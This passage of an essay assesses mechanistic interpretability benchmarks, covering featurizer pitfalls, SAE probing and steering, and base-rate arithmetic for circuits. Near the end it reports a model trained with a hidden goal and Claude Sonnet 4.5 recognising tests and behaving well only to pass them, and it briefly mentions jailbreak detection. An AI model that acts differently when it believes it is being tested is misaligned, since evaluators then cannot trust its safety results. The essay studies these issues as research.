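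These gains could therefore reflect a better location for the facts about cities. They could also reflect better training on the quantity that MIB measures, since the entries, like DAS, learn directly from swaps. A score on an untrained network would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the organisers' tables don't include one. The tables also list only one test set for the city facts, while the other tasks have a public and a private one.

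### A perfect score for a false claim

The organisers base their warning on *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which proved that almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm if there is no limit on the featurizer.

Suppose a network receives two coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has computed the answer by its middle layer, where the activation vector is (answer, second coin). The later layers pass the answer to the output and do not use the second number.

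Suppose someone claims that the middle layer stores the first coin and that the later layers compare it with the second. This is false because the later layers don't compare anything. To test the claim, they use a featurizer that flips the first number whenever the second number is 1, which turns (answer, second coin) into (first coin, second coin). The featurizer is invertible because applying it again restores the original vector.

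A run on tails and heads gives the vector (1, 1), because the coins differ, and the featurizer turns it into (0, 1). A second run, on heads and tails, gives (1, 0), which the featurizer leaves unchanged. The experimenter copies the first coordinate of the second run's featurized vector into the first run's, which gives (1, 1), or two heads. Converting this back flips the first coordinate and gives (0, 1), so the network outputs 0. The claimed algorithm also predicts 0, because two heads match.

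The same thing happens for all 16 pairs of inputs, so IIA is 100%. But the featurizer made the comparison when it converted the coordinates back, and the network only passed on the result.

A swap along a single direction, as in DAS, can't do this. Suppose the original input is two tails, whose vector is (0, 0), and the swap is along a direction (c, s) of length 1. If the new value comes from two heads, whose vector is (0, 1), the answer coordinate becomes cs. If it comes from tails and heads, whose vector is (1, 1), the answer coordinate becomes c² + cs. The claimed algorithm must output 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. But c² + cs is never smaller than cs, so if the network outputs 1 whenever this coordinate is high enough, at least one swap must fail. Restricting the featurizer to rotations with one swapped direction would have exposed the false claim.

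### The general argument

Sutter and colleagues prove the general result by building a suitable map one layer at a time. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. If every input produces a different activation vector, the vector identifies the input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore calculate any variable of the algorithm from it and put that variable in a coordinate of its own.
2. A swap combines this variable from one input with the remaining coordinates from another. The algorithm gives a definite answer for this combination.
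3. If the rest of the network can produce every possible answer, some activation vector leads to the required one. The inverse map can send the combination to that vector.
4. The map keeps whatever later steps of the algorithm will need in spare coordinates, and the construction continues in the next layer.

The proof relies on five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and every answer must be reachable from every layer. The network must have enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable a place and leave one neuron spare in each layer. Finally, the network must solve the task without intervention.

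These assumptions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that, if one ignores rounding, a randomly initialised transformer keeps different inputs distinct with probability 1. The assumption that every answer is reachable can fail in theory because of limits in a language model's output layer, but they cite evidence that it mostly holds in practice.

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited examples or that it would work on new ones. Building the map may require complete knowledge of the network and of every input, which Sutter and colleagues compare to an extreme form of overfitting.

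### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity and measured IIA on held-out examples. Their non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, so they were always invertible.

Their first task gives a small network two pairs of number groups. The network must answer yes when the groups match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With rotations, IIA for this algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer, which a researcher would normally take to mean that the individual checks are no longer easy to find there. With a non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the checks can be found. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached more than 80% IIA.

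They then used the Mary and John task with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. These models can't do the task, so they can't be carrying out an algorithm for it. The result also goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

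Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start. With rotations, IIA rose roughly as the model improved and was close to perfect only at the end of training. This suggests that rotations measured something about the model, although their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to trust the linear results here but can't justify the preference formally.

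Every kind of map failed on an algorithm that just stores the first group of numbers until the end, scoring near 50%, which is chance. The non-linear map scored above 99% on its training data when given 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when given 1.28 million. So it could memorise a small set but lacked the capacity to build the general map that the theorem describes, which means a real featurizer has limits even if nobody sets them deliberately.

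The most useful failure was low IIA on the Mary and John task when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names, and the usual held-out test didn't reveal this because it reused names from the training sentences.

### Dormant pathways and competing explanations

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues describe an earlier dispute about the kind of swap DAS uses. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping along a learned direction can change a model's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature the experimenter is looking for. The diagonal swap in the earlier addition network example produces this kind of illusion because it activates a normally idle coordinate.

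In a published reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swap and depend on how one defines causality. Changing the diagonal direction changes the answer, which makes it causal under one definition, but the model never uses it in an ordinary run, which rules it out under another. Both definitions are coherent, but someone who wants to know how the model normally adds needs the second. Atticus Geiger, one of MIB's lead authors, co-wrote both the original critique and the reply, so the benchmark's builders knew about the problem.

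Maxime Méloux and colleagues raised a different problem, also in 2025. According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, they found that several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match several different parts of it. The two-coin example illustrates this too. A featurizer that changes nothing gives perfect IIA for the claim that the middle layer stores the answer. The flipping featurizer does the same for the claim that the layer stores the first coin and, if the experimenter swaps the other coordinate, for the claim that it stores the second coin to be compared later. Only the first of these three claims describes what the later layers do.

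The same applies to circuits, since a network with redundant parts may have several faithful ones. A new method that finds a slightly more faithful circuit may have found another of these circuits rather than a more accurate explanation.

### Remedies, and which of them MIB requires

MIB requires featurizers to be invertible, which ensures that replacing a value with itself leaves the activation vector unchanged. This requirement doesn't solve the problem, because the flip in the coin example is invertible, as are all the maps in the theorem and the experiments of Sutter and colleagues.

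The most direct remedy is to limit how complex the featurizer can be. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the model stores the relevant information linearly. But the model may not store it that way. They cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, so a strict limit could make a researcher miss something real. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The test proves almost nothing without a limit, but adding one makes the result depend on an assumption about the model that the test can't check.

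Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a complex classifier can learn a concept itself instead of reading it from the model. Their proposals included measuring how much a probe could memorise and reporting accuracy together with complexity. Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled. Reporting a score for each level of complexity still seems better than reporting only the highest score, since a variable that a simple map can find is more likely to be one that the model makes available. MIB's rules set no limit on a featurizer's complexity, and competitors could upload code for their own.

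Random networks provide another control. If a map scores 100% on both a trained model and an untrained one, the score isn't evidence of what the model learned. If it scores 90% on the trained model and 20% on the untrained one, the difference must come from training. This control wouldn't catch every error, because the coin network does solve its task and the false claim about it still scores 100%. But it would have caught the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models, and it requires only one more training run for each featurizer. MIB's baseline of swapping the whole vector can't replace it, because that baseline measures the score without a featurizer rather than the score a flexible featurizer can reach without a trained model.

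MIB provides some protection because its private Mary and John test uses new names, and the maps of Sutter and colleagues failed under that kind of change. But nobody entered that task in the variable track, so the new names did not protect the competition's scores.

A stronger test would apply the same featurizer to a different task. If certain coordinates encode a city's country, swapping them should also change the model's answer about the city's currency, even if the featurizer was never trained on currency questions. A featurizer that had only learned to produce the right answers to one kind of question would probably fail. MIB trains and scores each featurizer on the same task, so competitors had no reason to run this test.

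## Who is bound by a benchmark, and what a good score proves

Peer reviewers accepted two incompatible explanations of the permutation networks, and errors have also passed the benchmarks. The table compares these cases, and its last column shows who found each missed error.

| Test | Known in advance | Does it depend on changing the network? | Error it exposed | Error it missed | Who found the missed error |
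|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review of the permutation papers | The right output for all 14,400 inputs | Both papers included interventions | None that stopped publication | A network that can't use cosets gives the same intervention results | A third research team |
| InterpBench | The circuit that training built into each network | Swaps define the answer key, but AUROC only compares lists of connections | Node-level subnetwork probing does worse than ACDC, though hand-found circuits had made them look equal | A method can have a high AUROC and miss over 40% of the true connections | Tan and colleagues |
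| SAEBench | Labels for texts and facts, but not the model's own concepts | For chosen latents, only RAVEL and unlearning test the model's behaviour | SAEs that reconstruct better can have worse absorption | SCR and TPP are noisy and can rank better SAEs lower | Chanin |
| MIB, circuits | One built-in circuit, and nothing about the internals of ordinary models | Yes, on ordinary models | Exact patching, nearly perfect on GPT-2 small, did worse than chance on the known circuit | Faithfulness can favour the circuit that reproduces behaviour less well | Geng and colleagues |
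| MIB, variables | The answers that a proposed algorithm predicts | Yes | SAE latents rarely locate a variable better than raw coordinates do | A flexible featurizer can score 100% on an untrained model | Sutter and colleagues |

Requiring an intervention didn't prevent these errors, since MIB scores ordinary models only by intervening on them. Critics found the errors by running comparisons that the original tests lacked, such as a network with no cosets or an untrained model. Chanin had helped build the benchmark he criticised, but most of the other critics were outsiders. Because the networks, code and scoring rules were public, they could rerun the tests, which isn't possible with a review.

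### Benchmarks and reviewers compared

Benchmarks can cover work that never reaches a committee, but only if it fits their format, whereas a reviewer can assess a claim about anything. To enter MIB, for example, a method has to produce output MIB can score, such as a ranking of connections for one of a handful of tasks.

Benchmarks are also more consistent than review committees, though their scores can vary even when the formula is fixed. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. Repeated runs on one SAE gave steady RAVEL scores but erratic TPP scores.

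Reviewers can keep a paper out of a conference, but a low benchmark score doesn't hurt researchers unless they publish it, and they decide whether to run the test at all. Reviewers can also ask for a control that suits the particular claim, while a benchmark makes the same comparisons for every method.

Reviewers are usually more independent as well. Conferences try to stop people from reviewing their own work or their collaborators' work, but no such rule applies to benchmarks, and benchmark builders' own methods have often scored well. EAP-IG and DAS did well on MIB, and Matryoshka SAEs did well on SAEBench. Authors also tend to run the tests themselves and can choose the settings and the number of attempts, though MIB's private test set is an exception.

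Benchmarks would have more influence if reviewers required the scores. It's unclear how often reviewers have held back a paper because it lacked a SAEBench or MIB result, and the benchmarks' maintainers can't make anyone ask for one.

Laboratories have even less reason to submit to a benchmark, because they don't need a conference's permission to release a model or a research tool. Google DeepMind adopted SAEBench's favoured design for Gemma Scope 2 without publishing SAEBench scores for it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic led by Trenton Bricken reported that classifiers built from SAE latents slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a single dataset, which outsiders couldn't obtain. Another team failed to reproduce the advantage on other data and, without the original dataset, couldn't tell whether the difference in data was the reason.

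### AxBench and the people who answered it

A benchmark can still put pressure on people who never agreed to use it. Most SAE benchmarks rank SAEs against each other, but Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them with methods that don't use SAEs. (Zhengxuan Wu, who led this work, is not the Wu who led the permutation study.) They tested detection, which means recognising whether a text contains a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering, which means making a model work the concept into its answers. They ran the tests on two layers in each of two Gemma models, with 500 concepts per layer.

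For steering, a language model judged each answer on how well it included the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (r) and how fluent it was (f). Each score was 0, 1 or 2, and the overall score was their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often.

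| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, using the latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, using the latent that best fits labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
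| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best for steering. The comparison between the two SAE rows matters most for causal evidence. Choosing latents with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. Someone who judged these methods by detection alone would have learned almost nothing about which ones could change the model's behaviour.

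The AxBench team invented ReFT-r1, the best of the methods that edit activations directly. But the comparison with SAEs doesn't depend on ReFT-r1, because subtracting one average from another also beat SAEs.

According to its subtitle, AxBench found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and people who thought this underrated SAEs reran the benchmark. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to words in the input, while others push the model towards particular words in its output, and the same latent rarely does both. To find the second type, they strongly boosted a latent while the model read "In my experience," and checked whether the words associated with that latent became more likely.

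Steering only with latents that did well on this check gave scores of 0.546 and 0.470 on the two layers of the larger model, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from selecting the right features. But they got 0.293 and 0.387 when they ran the benchmark without any selection, so selection added about 0.25 on one layer and only 0.08 on the other. The rest of the gain must come from other differences between the two teams' procedures. Rejecting a latent also seems to remove its concept from the average. If so, the selected SAEs were scored on an easier set of concepts than the other methods, whose scores cover all 500.

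Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels instead. They compared each latent's activations with the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their other checks. With these labels, SAEs came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums, though prompting still did better. Dropping the only causal check in the selection, which they had borrowed from Arad and colleagues, made little difference. This surprised them because a latent that fires on baseball posts doesn't necessarily make a model write about baseball.

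They had also changed the test by using popular tags as concepts instead of AxBench's machine-written descriptions. Prompting improved with the simpler labels too. The original AxBench paper had already attributed the poor SAE results at least partly to bad labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found that in several cases the judge gave a concept score of 0 to text that was clearly about the concept. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, one such mistake turns a perfect 2 into a 0. A trial with Danish students found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule out such a bias.

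The claim that prompting beats SAEs at steering has survived these responses, but the size of the gap between SAEs and the other methods now looks much less certain. That is a decent outcome for a voluntary benchmark. People responded because it had produced an unfavourable result about something they cared about, and because they could run the same test. A method that nobody defends or attacks would not get this scrutiny.

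### Baselines that made the advantage disappear

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs help with probing on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or spotting ungrammatical sentences. To imitate a practitioner with several methods available, they picked whichever did best on validation data and measured how well it did on new data. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process.

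This prevents lucky results from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test. With plenty of training data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. SAE probes didn't help when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when labels were wrong.

They also tended to generalise worse. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French. Its label mentioned living rooms but didn't indicate that the latent would do worse in French.

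Bricken's team had reported a small advantage for SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline could produce one. When the SAE probes and the baselines both used only the last word of a text, the SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used every word and the baselines still used only the last. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines also had a good way of using the whole text.

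This happened to them repeatedly. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, they say they had really wanted SAEs to win and were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they looked hard for a strong baseline. For example, one SAE latent drew their attention to wrongly labelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset. They later found that ordinary logistic regression also picked out such sentences, although the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled ones.

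In a comparison of eight SAE designs released over about two years, including Matryoshka, the newer ones performed slightly better at probing, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

SAEBench now includes the 113 datasets as sae-probes, which was the most reliable score in Chanin's audit. But an author who uses sae-probes only to rank SAEs leaves out the comparison with ordinary probes, which was the main point of the original study.

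Kantamneni and colleagues call probing "still a proxy metric" and accept that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give only a small advantage over an ordinary probe. A failure at probing therefore doesn't show that the latents are meaningless.

### What changed Google DeepMind's mind

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided to give SAEs lower priority after investing heavily in them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post that no reviewer had to approve. Three members of the team had co-written SAEBench, but the experiment described in the post was the team's own.

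The task was to detect users asking a chat model for something harmful. The team trained its classifiers on some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) and tested them on others. It also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as asking how many words a harmful sentence contains. The team hoped that a classifier built from a few meaningful latents would ignore accidental patterns and work better on new jailbreaks.

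Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did clearly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE was discarding information about harmful intent.

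The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The team fixed this before comparing the methods. Smith and colleagues point out that the fix may have helped the linear probes, which might otherwise have relied on the brackets.

SAEBench's rankings help someone decide which SAE to train, but they could not have settled whether the team should work on SAEs at all. For that, the team needed to compare SAEs with a strong method of another kind. Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also cited negative results from Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, AxBench on steering, and Eoin Farrell and colleagues on removing dangerous knowledge.

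These other results were less independent than they look. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, both on the Google DeepMind team, had co-written the probing study, and their colleague Arthur Conmy had co-written the study on removing knowledge. Only AxBench came from a separate group, and its authors thank Nanda for advice on selecting latents. The findings may all be right, and the team deserves credit for publishing evidence against an approach it had put work into. But this was closer to one group changing its mind than to several groups reaching the same conclusion independently.

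The change was also partial, since the team said it would keep SAEs as a tool and Google DeepMind later released Gemma Scope 2. Still, a comparison with strong baselines affected what people at a major laboratory worked on, and there is no record of a SAEBench ranking having a comparable effect.

### Choosing a proxy and noticing when it fails

In late 2025 the same team generalised the lesson in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda (2025) also presented as a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The post recommends testing research on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that indicates progress towards a goal nobody can test yet. It says researchers should ask whether success on the task would make them believe the goal was closer. The team says its earlier effort to improve reconstruction was a mistake by that standard, because nobody could say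 what a somewhat lower reconstruction error meant.

The post says work on GPT-2 small, toy models and purpose-built models needs a stronger justification, because these settings are so artificial that findings may not carry over. That covers all of InterpBench and part of MIB. But researchers also know the most about the right answer in these settings, so following the advice means accepting less certainty about the answer in exchange for more relevance.

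In one of the post's examples, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who didn't know what it was, tried to discover it. Like InterpBench, this test has an answer key, but it uses a more realistic model and lets investigators choose any method. It tests whether they found the goal, but not whether they correctly described the computation behind it.

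Others think the whole approach will push understanding aside. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical post, describes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and one for changing its behaviour, and argues that "the metric one eats the other". AxBench gives this worry some support. Prompting won the steering test without revealing anything about how the model works, so a field that rewarded only that score would have no reason to study internals. The hidden-goal experiment is a reasonable answer because it measures knowledge about the model. But tests like that take far more work than running a script, and researchers may well drift towards the easier ones.

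*A Pragmatic Vision* itself discusses Goodhart's law, using the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss real deception. The post advises researchers to attack their own proxies regularly, looking for ways the score could rise without real progress. Critics reply that this advice leaves out when to do it, who should do it, and how to recognise when a proxy has stopped tracking its goal.

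The post's leading example shows how hard that can be. In Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that tracked its awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. According to the post, SAEs did no better than this simple method.

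The subtraction provided causal evidence about the model Anthropic wanted to release, which is more than any benchmark could have provided. But the researchers had reason to look because a score of zero was hard to believe. If the rate had fallen to 3%, it might have passed for an improvement. The correction was also only partial, so the true rate may not be 8%.

Asking researchers to attack their own proxies is probably not enough, because many of the errors in the table came to light only when someone else tried a new control. A laboratory that keeps its proxy task private gives up that outside checking. Google DeepMind at least described its task in detail, though some of its chat data was internal.

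### What a good method tells you about one circuit

Even if a benchmark measured a method's error rates exactly, a good score wouldn't prove that any particular finding is correct. Most of a network's connections are outside the circuit, so even a small error rate on them produces many false positives.

Take a network with 1,000 connections, of which 2%, or 20, belong to the circuit. A method catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 18 true connections and 49 false ones (5% of 980). Of the 67 connections it reports, 18 are right, which is 27%. In general, if a share p of the connections belongs to the circuit, the method catches a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share q of the others, then the share of flagged connections that are right is

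sp / (sp + q(1 − p))

This method would look excellent on a benchmark and could easily have an AUROC above 0.9. The table shows the effect of changing p while s and q stay the same.

| Share that is really there | Share of the method's reports that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 5.7% (the median circuit in InterpBench) | 52% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 1% | 15% |

A researcher studying an ordinary language model doesn't know which row applies, because the circuit's size is one of the things they are trying to find out.

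The same arithmetic applies to detecting concepts in text. AxBench repeated its detection test with 3,600 extra negative examples, so that only about 1% of the passages contained the concept. The methods' ranking hardly changed, which is reassuring for anyone choosing a method, but a user who gets an alert from the top-ranked method still has to allow for how rare the concept is.

Retesting the flagged connections can help a lot. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it keeps about 16 of the 18 true connections and two or three of the 49 false ones, so about 87% of what remains is right. If both tests make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing and most of the remaining connections are still wrong. Two methods that rely on the same kind of swap, with the same pairs of prompts, may well share their mistakes, so the follow-up should use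 a different intervention or different prompts. It also has to be done on the model the claim is about.

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly answer that a method with a known error rate is still better evidence than one whose error rate is unknown. In the example, a researcher would give each connection a 2% chance of belonging to the circuit before running the method, and a 27% chance if the method flags it. The odds in favour rise eighteenfold, from 1:49 to 18:49. Without a benchmark, a reviewer would see 67 plausible connections and a persuasive diagram, but nobody could calculate that improvement or know how much more testing the circuit needed.

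That answer is right wherever the error rates apply, but few benchmarks supply them. Counting false alarms requires knowing the true circuit or the true concepts, and researchers know these mainly for artificial data and for networks they built themselves. A RAVEL score of 0.72 or a CPR of 1.83 doesn't measure how often a method is wrong. InterpBench can measure this, but only for small networks that each do one task. Even on those same networks, EAP's rank changed between two studies. Anyone who applies InterpBench's error rates to a language model assumes that the method fails equally often there, which nobody has measured.
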